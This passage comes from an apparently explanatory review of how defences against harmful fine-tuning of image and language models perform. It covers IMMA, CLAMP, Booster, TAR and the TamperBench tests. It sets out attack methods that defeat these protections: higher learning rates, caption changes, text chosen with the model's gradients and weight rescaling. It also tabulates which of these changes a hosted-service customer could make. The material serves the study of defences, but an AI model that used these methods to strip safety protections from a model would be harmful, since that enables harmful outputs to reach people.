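|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Training images from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions without the artist's name | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Images altered using the immunized model's gradients | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| All three changes to the data | 6.2 | 15.5 |
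| Three times the learning rate | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Ten times the learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Weights rescaled without changing the outputs (by a factor of 10) | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Every change weakened both defences. Removing the artist's name from the captions while keeping the same images cut IMMA's protection by more than half, apparently because the defence had learned to respond more to the name than to the style. Li and colleagues found that the weight changes from immunization amplified the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, but other artists' names only 11 to 15 times.

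The higher learning rates hardly changed the undefended model's results, so protection fell mainly because the immunized models produced better imitations. MIMA did even worse, with its average protection falling from 20.8 to −5.3 at ten times the learning rate. At that rate, an attacker would have been slightly better off with the immunized model than with the undefended one.

The condition-number method's average protection on four classification tasks fell from 16.7 to 7.1 when Adam, which partly compensates for uneven curvature, replaced plain gradient descent. Protection also fell, from 21.0 to 6.7 on a car-identification task, when the defender had to use synthetic images instead of real ones. The synthetic-image test may be closer to a real defender's position, since nobody can collect an attacker's data in advance.

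Simulating the new attack while building the defense didn't restore protection. Li and colleagues rebuilt IMMA and CLAMP using three times the original learning rate, then attacked them at that same rate. Average protection was 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, lower than when the defenders had prepared for the original rate. Preparing IMMA with five different captions, all containing the artist's name, gave almost no extra protection against captions that omitted the name.

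### CLAMP on language models

Li and colleagues tested CLAMP on three small language models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 596 harmful requests to build the defence, 238 others for the attack and 358 more to test the result. Two classifiers labelled each answer as harmful or not.

CLAMP worked very well against the ordinary attack. After that attack, the immunized models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of the test requests, depending on the model and classifier. The researchers then used the immunized model's gradients to choose text to add to the training requests, without changing the training settings. This raised the share of harmful answers to between 59.8% and 82.3%. The altered data also made the attack more effective against the undefended models, and CLAMP's advantage over them largely disappeared.

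Even the best of 128,000 random additions produced harmful shares at least 45 points lower than the attack did, so the attack depended on choosing the text with detailed access to the model. Someone who downloads the weights has that access, but a customer of a hosted service normally doesn't. Li and colleagues didn't report whether text chosen for one model would also work against another.

These experiments are good evidence that a defence can overfit to a simulated attack, but they don't show how much protection Booster or Antibody would lose. The models were small, and the language tests changed only the data. For attacks that change the training objective, the best evidence is still Feng and colleagues' finding that defences built for supervised attacks do little against reinforcement learning.

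### A common set of attacks

Each team usually chooses its own attacks, so a common test is more useful for comparing defences. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it met a harmful request. For every model, at least one attack reached a score above 0.74 while reducing the model's general ability by no more than 10%.

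The published TAR model did slightly better than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of questions correctly on a general knowledge and reasoning test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves, using the settings in the original papers, and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Under malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had average harmfulness scores within 0.04 of the undefended model's when protected by Booster, SDD or two other methods. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' accuracy on the general test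 from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet these models' average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

Default settings may have put some methods at a disadvantage, because a defence tuned for Llama2-7B can need different settings on a newer model. Hossain and colleagues tuned two methods, Booster and a version of TAR, but neither withstood a full-strength LoRA attack. Models defended with either method scored at least 0.82 after the attack, with or without tuning.

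These results fit a wider pattern described in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. The review found that developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in outside tests was several hundred. Another framework, *TamperTest*, measures harmfulness and ability throughout an attack and combines them into a resistance score. Unlike a score taken only at the end, this could distinguish a defence that fails at once from one that holds until near the end.

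### Which failures could a customer cause?

Developers of defences for hosted services can reply that most of these attacks are outside their threat model, because customers supply the data and the provider controls the rest. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues describe the failures of Representation Noising and TAR as corner cases and argue that work on alignment-stage defences should continue.

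"Corner cases" is a poor description of failures that appeared when someone repeated the original attack with shuffled data. But the broader reply is reasonable, because a customer could make only some of the changes.

| Change to the attack | Could a customer make it? |
|---|---|
| More examples or a higher harmful ratio | Yes, unless the provider limits or screens uploads |
| Harmful data unlike the defender's | Yes, if it passes screening |
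| Repeating the same job | Yes, by paying again |
| Higher learning rate or more epochs | Only as far as the provider allows |
| Reinforcement learning | Only if the service offers it |
| Different optimizer, schedule or training software | Usually not |
| Data designed with the model's gradients | Not directly |
| Rescaling the weights or changing internal activations | No |

The reply therefore answers much of the evidence from TamperBench and the tests of rescaled weights, but not the first three rows. Booster's score of 50.9 after 2,500 examples came from an ordinary customer job at the usual learning rate, with no access to the weights. Unfamiliar harmful data is also a realistic problem. It defeated Representation Noising, though BECON still gave good protection against a dataset it had not used.

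Customers can also weaken a model without uploading anything harmful. After harmless fine-tuning in TamperBench, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35. CRL, a defence that disrupts the model's activations on harmful text, lowered this to 0.26 but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks.

In the test by Hossain and colleagues that most resembled a small job on a hosted fine-tuning service, the attacker used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned each defence against the strongest version of this attack they could find, then searched for new attack settings. Tuned Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On that model, tuned Booster also lowered the general test score by 8 percentage points, compared with 14 at its default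 settings. The attacker could choose training settings that a provider would normally fix, which made the test harder for the defences. But the test was easier in other ways, because customers of a real service might run thousands of steps on data with a much higher proportion of harmful examples.
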